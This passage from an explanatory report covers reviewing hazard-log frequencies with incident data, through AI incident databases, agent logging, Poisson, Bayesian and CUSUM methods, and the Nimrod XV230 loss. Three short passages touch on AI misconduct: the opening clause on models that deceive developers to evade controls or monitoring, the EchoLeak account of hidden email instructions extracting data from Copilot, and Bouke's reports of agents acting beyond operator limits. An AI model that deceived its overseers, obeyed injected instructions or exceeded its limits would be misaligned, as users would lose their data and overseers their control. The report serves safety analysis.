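The deception clause comes closest to a rule on near misses. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was harmed. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. New York's legislators originally required far greater harm, at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or a billion dollars in damage, before they adopted California's wording. Under that original version, an operator could have had many smaller accidents without having to report any.

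### What AI incident databases leave out

Public databases collect some of the events that fall below these thresholds. The AI Incident Database counts events that nearly caused harm as incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news for events. The OECD calls an event an incident only if it led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. Incident counts from the two sources can therefore show different trends for the same type of failure.

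Incident records also lack an agreed unit for counting. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand people, the count could be one or a thousand, and an analyst has to know which to calculate a frequency. Changes in reporting can also distort the counts. The AI Incident Database, for example, runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions.

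Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Developers run automated monitors that screen a model's inputs and outputs and search stored logs for problems. These monitors miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and monitors detected the rest. An operator that made it harder for customers to complain could lose more than a third of its record and mistake the drop for an improvement. The figure also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

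### Which logs to keep

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing the web or running code. A report that an agent did something harmful is of little use for finding a change in operating conditions if nobody can reconstruct what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what developers and the companies that deploy agents should include in a report, and what they should store in case investigators ask for it.

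| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, such as tool outputs that do not identify the user | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including its written reasoning, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact versions of the model and the system; settings needed to repeat the run; links to public documentation | Technical documentation; a log of changes to training, data and surrounding software for each version |
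| Tools | Which tools the agent had, in which versions, and what they allowed it to do | What the agent did with each tool, how it got access, what state the tool was in, and any errors |

The change log lets investigators check whether a recent update introduced the problem. The activity logs can show changes in how people use the agent, which the change log does not record. For example, if customers who once asked an agent to summarise their email now ask it to pay their bills, the stored prompts will show this even though no developer changed anything.

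EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had misclassified the hidden text as the user's request or had classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix was adequate. To answer these questions, investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and a record of how Microsoft changed its defences.

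Companies may delete logs before anyone reviews them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. With a 30-day limit, an operator that reviews its hazard log every six months would have full records for only the most recent month. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, as when an agent helps with financial decisions. A company could also keep monthly counts of tasks and errors after it deletes the logs, which would show how much the system was used without keeping users' text.

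Public reports rarely include the number of attempts behind an incident. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examines 22 reports of agents that acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators had set. The reports describe the attempt that succeeded but not how many came before it or how many the safeguards blocked. A reader therefore cannot distinguish one success in five attempts from one in five thousand, or tell whether agents have begun to try more often or the safeguards have become weaker. In nine of the 22 reports, it is also unclear whether the agent could have finished its task within the limits.

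Bouke would have every incident report state:

- whether the task was possible within the limits
- whether the agent had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it
- what let the action through, such as open internet access or an exposed password
- how many agents were involved, and any channel they shared
- when the event happened, when someone detected it and when the company disclosed it

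These fields would make an event easier to explain, and the dates would show how long it went unnoticed, but they would not give a rate. Bouke wants a record of every attempt, including blocked ones, so that a rate can be calculated. Companies could produce this record from the kind of logs Ezell and colleagues describe.

### Reading narratives for new hazards

Reviewers looking for hazards missing from the log depend on written accounts of events. In aviation, NASA has collected many such accounts through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Each report has a free-text narrative and coded fields such as the weather and the phase of flight.

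Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, reproduce one. The coded fields mention icing, darkness and failed navigation equipment. In the narrative, the crew describe a warning about the slats, movable panels on the front of the wing, and an emergency landing. The last sentence adds that the maintenance log already contained two entries for the same problem. For anyone checking a frequency this is the most important fact in the report, and none of the coded fields contains it. (In the American crash data, the narrative is one of the fields that companies can ask to keep confidential.)

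Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of narratives closely, so Mascia and colleagues tried using language models to draw hazard scenarios from them. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a crew having to divert to another airport. The program generates a combination of factors and an account of how they could lead to that outcome. It also shows the most similar reports, so the analyst can check the scenario against real events.

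They drew 10,000 reports at random, discarded those with no recorded outcome, and set aside 1,993 of the remaining 9,964 for comparison. They asked three small language models for scenarios leading to one of ten outcomes, 20 times each. They varied whether the prompt included three real reports as examples and whether the model had received extra training on such reports. A scenario was invalid if, for example, it had the wrong format or led to an outcome other than the one requested. To measure realism, they compared each scenario with the most similar report they had set aside.

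The set-up judged best used a Llama model with three examples and no extra training, and it produced invalid scenarios 13% of the time. Without the examples, the same model produced them only 4% of the time, but its scenarios had much less in common with real events. On a scale from 0 (the same factors) to 1 (no factors in common), the average distance from the nearest real report was 0.80 without examples and 0.54 with them. Extra training mostly made the results worse. When the prompts contained no examples, it raised the share of invalid scenarios to between 86% and 98%.

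In a second version, a search algorithm assembles a combination of factors, favouring those linked to the chosen outcome in past reports, and the language model then writes only the narrative. This version produced no invalid scenarios, and its narratives varied much less in realism.

The measure of realism gives higher scores to scenarios that resemble past reports, so a scenario containing something truly unfamiliar would score badly, as Mascia and colleagues recognise. This limits what the results mean for finding new hazards. They use "novel" to mean a new combination of known factors. Applied to the shuttle, the method might suggest rain together with a school and a parked delivery van, but it would not suggest delivery robots if no report had mentioned one. The study also did not test whether analysts who use the tool find hazards they would otherwise miss.

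The method also cannot correct a frequency, because the search algorithm checks whether a combination of factors has occurred before, not how often. Mascia and colleagues want qualified analysts to review every scenario and judge its severity before anything enters the hazard log.

### Cost, privacy and blame

Some researchers, including two whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, want the law to require reports of all AI incidents and near misses. The most common objection is the burden on companies. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, since the duplicates added little and sometimes confused its investigators. The agency estimates that the revised order takes companies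 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about ten full-time jobs across the whole industry, which seems a small burden for a main source of information on defects in these vehicles.

Near misses would be far more numerous, and an authority that reads each report by hand could overlook the serious ones. The British proposal largely avoids this problem by asking manufacturers for rates and reserving detailed reports for events that need investigation. Minor events are also worth recording, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total, and only a wide record would reveal that.

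The American order has critics on both sides. Marsh (2026), who runs a small company called Robo Shepherd, objects in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that "crash" is a loaded term and includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. This is a fair complaint about league tables of crashes but a weaker argument against collecting the data, because an event that the manufacturer could not influence may still show that traffic around its vehicles has changed. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival in 2025 but complained that the new version dropped some reports and did little about under-reporting. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, it called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

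Privacy is harder to settle because an agent's logs may contain its user's emails, purchases and passwords. Ezell and colleagues propose redacting the reports and showing full logs only to investigators, but the company would still have to store those logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal information from supposedly anonymized data. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

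Companies also have reason to fear the consequences of reporting. Perren expects that manufacturers who investigate their own events may shift blame to the regulator, since their findings could expose them to sanctions. NASA's aviation reporting system reduces this fear by keeping reports confidential, and an AI near-miss system could do the same. However, confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to account.

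## Recalculating a hazard's frequency from incident counts

After reviewers count a hazard's events and measure the distance driven, they still have to decide whether the frequency in the log is wrong. Even if the hazard occurs at exactly the assumed rate, some periods will have more events than expected and others fewer. Bloomfield and colleagues give no rule for distinguishing this chance variation from a real change, but reviewers can get one from ordinary statistics.

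The driverless shuttle's log assumes 0.5 failures to yield at pedestrian crossings per million kilometres. Suppose the operator now runs a large fleet, which has driven 4 million km since the last review, and the records show six failures. (The shuttle figures throughout are invented.)

### Testing the assumed frequency

The expected number of failures is the assumed rate times the exposure, or 0.5 × 4 = 2. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of exactly *k* events when *m* are expected is *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*! × e⁻ᵐ, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* and e is about 2.718. For three failures when two are expected, this is 2³ ÷ (1 × 2 × 3) × e⁻² ≈ 0.18.

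| Failures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 13.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

If the log's rate of 0.5 per million km is right, a review will therefore find six or more failures only 1.7% of the time. This is not the probability that the log is right, which also depends on how good the evidence for the 0.5 was. The observed rate is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 per million km, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 3.3. The true rate is probably above 0.5, but it could be anywhere from slightly above that to more than six times as high.

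Smaller counts are less informative. If the hazard log predicts half a failure in the first million kilometres, two or more will still occur by chance 9% of the time. Seeing two is therefore a reason to watch the entry, but weak grounds for changing it.

The test also misses many real changes. If the true rate had doubled to 1 per million km, the fleet would average four failures per review but reach six in only 21% of reviews. A committee that waits for six failures would usually need several reviews to notice the doubling.

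The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If one dirty camera caused all six in an afternoon, they are closer to one event than to six, and the assumption fails altogether if an attacker triggers failures on purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues use a statistical confidence level to cover chance, and engineers separately record the possibility of a wrong assumption as a defeater. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubts about independence in the calculation for systems that have not yet failed in testing.

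### False alarms in a long log

A real hazard log has many entries. Suppose it has 120, each with two expected events per review, and every recorded frequency is correct. Each entry has a 1.7% chance of six or more events, so the committee should expect about 120 × 0.017 = 2 alarms per review from chance alone. The probability of at least one alarm is 87%.

The committee could demand stronger evidence by keeping the chance of any false alarm in the whole log at 5%. Each entry's chance of a false alarm would then have to be about 0.04%, so an entry would need nine failures to raise an alarm. But a hazard whose rate had doubled would reach nine failures in only 2% of reviews. For a hazard that can kill someone, missing such an increase is worse than two false alarms per review, provided that the committee investigates an alarm before rewriting the entry.

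Testing the same entry repeatedly has a similar effect, because recalculating the probability after every new incident gives the total many chances to cross the threshold by luck. Drug regulators face this problem when they monitor side effects. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) describes a sequential test that continuously compares the observed count with the expected one, up to a maximum length of surveillance that the analyst sets in advance. One threshold then covers the whole period. The shuttle's operator could use such a test between its six-monthly meetings.

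### Updating the estimate

The Poisson test can show that 0.5 is doubtful, but the committee also needs a new figure. Entering 1.5 in the log would discard what the engineers knew beforehand, so the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to combine that knowledge with the new counts. The analyst describes the earlier knowledge as a probability distribution over possible rates, called the prior, then updates it with the counts to get a new distribution, called the posterior.

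The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for Poisson counts. Its two parameters, a shape and a rate, behave like a number of earlier events and the exposure in which they occurred. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. The analyst updates the prior by adding the new events to the shape and the new exposure to the rate. For example, a prior with shape 2 and rate 4 has a mean of 0.5 failures per million km. After six failures in 4 million km, the mean becomes (2 + 6) ÷ (4 + 4) = 1.0.

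A firmer prior moves less:

| Prior (shape, rate) | Mean before | Mean after | Probability that the true rate exceeds 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.5 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.0 | 41%, 95% |
| 20, 40 | 0.5 | 26 ÷ 44 = 0.59 | 47%, 78% |

Both analysts started from the same frequency in the hazard log and saw the same six failures. Because they used different priors, one would double the logged frequency and the other would barely change it. The outcome of the review can therefore depend on the choice of prior.

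The engineers who made the original estimate know best what it was based on, but they also have a reason to defend it. If they claim the equivalent of 40 million km of experience, they should be able to explain where that figure came from.

The nuclear industry often takes its priors from pooled records. Course material from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the example of a plant losing its outside power supply. The prior comes from a 2005 study of American plants and has a shape of 1.58 and a rate of 43.96 reactor years, so its mean is 0.036 events per year. The plant had one such event in 9.2 years, or 0.109 per year. Adding the event to the shape and the 9.2 years to the rate gives an updated mean of 2.58 ÷ 53.16 = 0.049 events per year. With a pooled prior, the operator can't choose one that makes the plant look safer, but the plant may differ from the average in ways that aren't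 visible in the pooled data.

Few shuttle operators have an industry record to draw on. The safety committee could instead agree on the prior's shape and rate when it opens the entry, before any counts arrive, and record both in the log with the evidence for them. If members cannot agree, they can run the update with each proposed prior, since the disagreement matters only if the priors lead to different decisions.

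### When nothing has happened

Suppose instead that the fleet had driven its 4 million km without a single failure to yield. The true rate could still be above the logged 0.5 per million km. At a rate of 0.75, the expected number of failures is three and the probability of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.75. In general, the upper limit after no failures is about three divided by the distance driven. The fleet would therefore need 6 million km without a failure to support the logged figure. With no failures over only 400,000 km, the upper limit would be 7.5 per million km, fifteen times the logged figure.

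A prior can reduce the distance needed, but with no events to correct it, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate meets our engineering goal". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

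For the shuttle, suppose the engineering goal is 0.05 failures per million km and the operator wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.5. The worst prior puts 90% of the belief exactly on 0.05 and the other 10% just above 0.5. Each kilometre without a failure makes the higher rate less likely, and confidence reaches 95% after about 1.7 million km. If the engineers were initially only 10% confident in their goal, they would need 11.4 million km, nearly twice the distance required without a prior.

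Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatal crashes. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Their method requires only 69 million for someone who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, but 476 million for someone who starts out 10% confident. Deaths make their method far stricter. In an example with one death and a tighter claim, their method requires 3.9 billion miles, while the classical calculation requires 243 million.

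The approach also assumes a constant failure rate, and it cannot support a claim better than the engineering goal, however long the clean record is. It still depends on judgement, since an overconfident engineer can write 90% as easily as choose a firm gamma prior. But a committee can question a single percentage more easily than the shape of a curve. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the percentage on evidence such as how well engineers have verified the simpler safety systems that can stop the car.

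### Splitting the count by condition

These calculations don't explain why the shuttle had six failures. Stored sensor readings show that five of the six happened in rain, although the shuttle drove only 0.5 million of its 4 million km in those conditions.

| | Distance (million km) | Failures | Rate per million km | Rate in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.3 |
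| Dry | 3.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| All | 4.0 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In dry weather, the shuttle performs as expected from the tests. In rain, the test rate gives 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.15 expected failures, and the Poisson probability of five or more is about 0.7%. The slightly larger share of rain (12.5% of the distance rather than the assumed 10%) explains almost none of the excess, because at the test rates it would raise the average failure rate only from 0.5 to 0.55. Engineers should look for something that has made the shuttle less reliable in rain, such as a worn sensor cover or an update, or check whether the rain in the tests was unrealistically light.

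If the share of driving done in rain rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.29 = 3.2 per million km, more than twice the current 1.5, even with no change in the vehicle. The operator could allow for this by recording separate frequencies for wet and dry roads in the log and weighting them by the share of driving in each condition.

Splitting the data makes each rate less certain because each part has fewer events. The rain rate of 10 is based on five failures, and its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 23. An analyst who tries rain, darkness, day of the week and a dozen other conditions will also find a striking difference somewhere by chance. It is safer to start with the conditions already listed as assumptions in the log.

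### Detecting a gradual rise

A rate may also rise gradually without any single review looking alarming. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million km every quarter and has 2, 3, 4 and then 6 failures. If two failures are expected per quarter, the first three counts are unremarkable, because four or more would occur by chance in one quarter out of seven.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. The analyst first chooses the rise worth detecting, here from a mean of two failures a quarter to four. The reference value lies between these two means and equals their difference divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, or (4 − 2) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2) = 2.885. Each quarter, the analyst subtracts this value from the count and adds the result to the running sum, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative.

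| Quarter | Failures | Failures minus 2.885 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.885 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.115 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.115 | 4.345 |

With an illustrative threshold of 4, the cumulative sum triggers an alarm in the fourth quarter. The Poisson test would also have flagged that quarter, because six failures is unusual even without considering earlier quarters. The cumulative sum is more useful if the rate doubles and stays at that level. If there were four failures every quarter, a committee that waits for six would never act, but the sum would rise by 1.115 each quarter and cross the threshold in the fourth, at 4.46.

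Analysts choose the threshold by the average run length, the mean time between false alarms when nothing has changed. For the shuttle, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 85 quarters and takes a little over four quarters on average to detect a doubling of the failure rate. Waiting for six failures in one quarter is slightly worse, with a false alarm every 60 quarters and an average delay of 4.7 quarters. Both methods are slow, and one false alarm per 85 quarters for each of 120 entries adds up to about 1.4 per quarter.

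A committee can respond differently to different alarms. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* suggests a yellow alert at an average run length of 20, an orange alert at 50 to start an investigation, and a red alert at 100 for an immediate response. After the investigation, the analyst resets the cumulative sum to zero, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* recommends for hospitals.

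If the operator has just installed a fix, it may be better to start the sum above zero. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave* uses this kind of "head start" to make the first alarm come sooner. If the shuttle's sum starts at 2 and the fleet still has four failures a quarter because the fix failed, the alarm comes after two quarters instead of four.

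Weather complicates this too, because failures rise every year in the wet autumn. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) uses call-centre data to show that analysts can adapt the cumulative sum to seasonal counts. The shuttle's analysts could calculate each quarter's expected count from the kilometres driven in wet and dry conditions that quarter.

Analysts also calculate the threshold as if they knew the normal rate, but they usually estimate that rate from a short record. In *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of ignoring the error in that estimate. False alarms came more often than intended in 40% to 60% of cases. Earlier advice was to collect at least 200 periods of normal data first, which would take 50 years for quarterly shuttle counts. Even 1,000 periods left considerable uncertainty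 when the average was only 0.1 events per period. If the baseline contains no events, the usual formulas set the threshold at zero, and the first event raises an alarm.

Heidema and colleagues propose stricter thresholds that limit this risk exactly, and they use outside knowledge of plausible rates to avoid making the chart too slow. Their method detected nine major outbreaks, with one false alarm, in past records of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among returning travellers. They assume independent counts at a steady normal rate, so their method would still need the seasonal correction.

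### Missing and mislabelled events

If people report a known and steady share of failures, the analyst can divide the recorded rate by that share. A change in the share is more likely to mislead. Suppose the original 0.5 came from a period when staff reported half of all failures, and the new button in the passenger app now brings in reports of all of them. The expected number of records rises from two to four, although the shuttle fails no more often. Six or more records would then occur by chance in 21% of reviews, not 1.7%, so reviewers who know about the button have much less reason for alarm.

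An operator can estimate the share by searching its driving logs for failures that nobody reported. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) explains that this often needs human reviewers, who can check only part of the material. Suppose they watch every clip that the software marks as suspicious and one in ten of the rest, and find four failures in the first group and one in the second. The best estimate is 4 + 10 = 14 failures. Ten of those come from a single clip, so an ordinary Poisson interval would be far too narrow. The paper develops confidence intervals for such weighted counts and recommends one that is reliable for rare, safety-critical events.

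The type of failure matters as well as the number. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail in two ways: by intervening needlessly in a driving plan, or by letting a dangerous one go ahead. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can't tell how many failures were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious calculation from such records can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

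The shuttle's emergency stops can't simply be counted as near misses, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. To find out whether it was, engineers have to reconstruct from the logged data what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad note that this reconstruction depends on the model used, but in their own calculations they assume each stop has been labelled correctly.

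### Estimating accidents from failed safeguards

Despite these difficulties, near misses are often the only events frequent enough to analyse. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses them to recalculate the probability of an accident that has not happened. It models the path from a cause to an accident as a chain of events with barriers between them, such as a backup system or emergency braking. Each barrier has a probability of working. When one fails in service, the analyst updates that probability and recalculates the probability of the accident.

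One example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centreline. If paint or weather hides the line, a barrier should switch the camera system off before the aircraft drifts off the side of the runway. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its prior probability of working is 0.75. To get more traffic through, the operator then lets the aircraft drift further before the camera system is switched off. In the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails four times by the original definition.

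The updated probability is (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 0.71. Denney and Pai also raise the probability of a hidden centreline from 5% to 6.7%. The estimated probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49, but the risk class remains "low". When the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the baseline. This breaches the safety target, even though no aircraft has left the runway.

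The ratio shows an increase that is not visible in the risk class, and its trend over time can serve as a safety indicator. Denney and Pai use it to detect "practical drift", in which people relax safeguards to improve performance and nothing bad happens for a while. They distinguish this from drift in the environment, which would appear as a change in the probabilities of the initiating causes. They also insist that the operator keep counting failures by the original definition after relaxing a barrier. If the shuttle's operator decided that passing within a metre of a pedestrian was now acceptable and stopped recording it, the measured failure rate would fall even though the danger had increased.

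The example also shows how a firm prior can mask a change. If the centreline is hidden in 5% of operations, the probability of it being hidden in four or more out of ten is about 0.1%. Such a result is much stronger evidence of a change than the shuttle's six failures, yet the estimate rises only to 6.7% because the prior carries the weight of 200 earlier observations. The calculation also overstates the barrier's reliability, because it counts the other six operations as successes while treating the centreline as visible in them, which would leave the barrier with nothing to do. If only the four operations with a hidden centreline count, the barrier failed every time, and its estimated probability of working falls to 24 ÷ 36 = 0.67.

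Denney and Pai present the numbers as illustrations. They assume that the tests represent real operations and that each trial is independent with the same chance of success. Their software passes only average values along the chain, so the result has no margin of error. They plan to add one and suggest conservative Bayesian inference as a possible extension.

### Old counts after an update

If the operator installs new software after the six failures, the old count no longer describes the current vehicle. But if the count restarts from zero, the fleet would have to drive 6 million kilometres without a failure to support the figure of 0.5. A fleet that gets an update every few weeks may never drive that far on one version.

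Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, prove that using the old version's record as the prior for the new one gives optimistic results even when the new software is certain to be better. In an invented example, suppose the old software was equally likely to have a rate of 10 or 0.1 failures per million km. The update has removed the worst faults, so the new software's rate is either 1 or 0.1. After 2 million km without a failure, an analyst who uses the old prior rules out the rate of 10 and concludes that the rate is 0.1. But software with a rate of 1 has about a 14% chance of covering that distance without a failure, so a rate of 1 is harder to rule out than a rate of 10, and the correct expected rate is 0.23.

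Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor count the old version's record as evidence for the new one, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further driving to support the same claim. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version drove.

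The last figure follows from the assumptions, although it looks absurd. The assessor had strong prior confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, and only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse connects the new version to that goal. A very long clean record for the old version can even worsen the result, because it leaves little doubt that the old version was excellent, and the remaining doubt is whether the new one is worse. An assessor with direct evidence about the new version's design should include it.

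The same method applies when the surroundings change and the vehicle does not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and on that basis the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 such summer situations. The benefit also levels off, because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is different. The argument does not work for a shuttle heading into a wetter season, since nobody could honestly say that the new conditions are no worse. The paper leaves software updates to later work.

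Because there is so little evidence for each new version, an operator can reduce the harm from a wrong estimate by limiting how much that version is driven. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a fleet grows in steps as its record of safe operation grows. The shuttle's operator could release an update to a few vehicles first, count their failures separately for wet and dry kilometres, and wait until that record supports releasing it to more.

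## Two aviation cases: Nimrod XV230 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two aviation disasters show how checking and recalculating a hazard's frequency can go wrong. Neither aircraft was an autonomous system, but official inquiries published how people had assessed the hazard beforehand, which is rare. The hazard log for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, contradicted the incident record, and nobody acted on the discrepancy before 14 people died. After one Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the American regulator recalculated a hazard's frequency and got a high figure, but let the aircraft keep flying until the next crash.

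### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 was flying over southern Afghanistan. About 90 seconds after it had taken on ten tonnes of fuel from a tanker aircraft, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another compartment. They sent a distress call and turned for Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, fighting in the area kept the military Board of Inquiry away from the crash site. Its members worked from the flight recorder, a damaged tape and evidence soldiers had collected. They concluded that fuel had escaped as the refuelling ended, run backwards and caught fire on a hot-air pipe, probably at a gap between two types of insulation. The fire began in a "dry bay", a compartment that sits beside a fuel tank but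 should contain no fuel itself. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the crew could not reach the bay to fight the fire.

The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger earlier. He published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct around 1969, extended it to supply an extra air-conditioning unit around 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment around 1989.

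### How the hazard log rated the fire

From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. For the Nimrod, the manufacturer BAE Systems identified and assessed the hazards, a project team at the Ministry of Defence dealt with the remaining risks, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

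When BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified". Some were both, so between 40% and 70% of the entries were unfinished. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot-air duct, had both labels. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. Many entries had only a vague recommendation for further work.

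The ministry's team then had to settle the open risks, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he accepted that a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

In the ministry's present grid, which may differ from the one the team used in 2004, a catastrophic accident graded "improbable" falls in class C, which is tolerable. If it is graded "remote", one step more likely, it falls in class B, which is undesirable.

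### What the leak records showed

Meanwhile, the Nimrod fleet was leaking fuel more and more often. SPE reports 0.5 leaks per thousand flying hours in 1980 and 3.5 in 2000, so the average interval between leaks fell from 2,000 flying hours to fewer than 300.

Most leaks are harmless, because an explosion also requires the fuel to reach the dry bay and touch exposed hot metal. If the chances of those two steps stay the same, seven times as many leaks make an explosion seven times as likely. Where each frequency band spans a factor of ten, a sevenfold rise moves a hazard up a band about 85% of the time (log₁₀ 7 ≈ 0.85). For H73, moving up one band would have been enough to change the risk class.

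Nobody made this calculation, because nobody was following the trend. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, Haddon-Cave lists the failure to monitor leaks or analyse past duct failures among management's failings. According to FlightGlobal, the Board of Inquiry had already concluded that the ministry failed to fully recognise the risk from leaks for around two decades. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the leaks had caused no alarm.

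Part of the rise could come from more diligent reporting, as with the bird strikes. The records were also incomplete. Two months after the crash, the RAF began requiring crews to report every fuel leak, and it received more than 300 reports in two years. An earlier count, which covered only some of the leaks, had found 111, according to *Nimrod Fuel Leaks*, a news item from the law firm Irwin Mitchell.

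It is also uncertain whether a leak of the usual kind caused the fire. The Board of Inquiry could not decide between a leaking pipe coupling and an overflow during refuelling. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow more likely, which might never have appeared in a count of leaks. Still, anyone investigating the rising leak rate would have had to ask where escaped fuel could go, and this would have led them to the hot duct however the fuel got out.

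In November 2004 the hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured in service. Haddon-Cave thought this "should have been a 'wake up call'". The safety case was still four months from completion, so the team could have reopened H73 without starting a new review. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the team did not consider what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. The RAF treated incidents as one-offs and did not apply the lessons of fuel leaks on its Harriers and Tornados to the Nimrod.

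The duct rupture on XV227 was a reason to look closely at the duct and its surroundings, which no one had yet properly assessed. It was not an exact precedent for what happened to XV230. A failed duct can damage nearby fuel seals and cause a leak, but Haddon-Cave ranked this the least likely of the three possible fuel sources in the review.

### Why reviewers and auditors missed it

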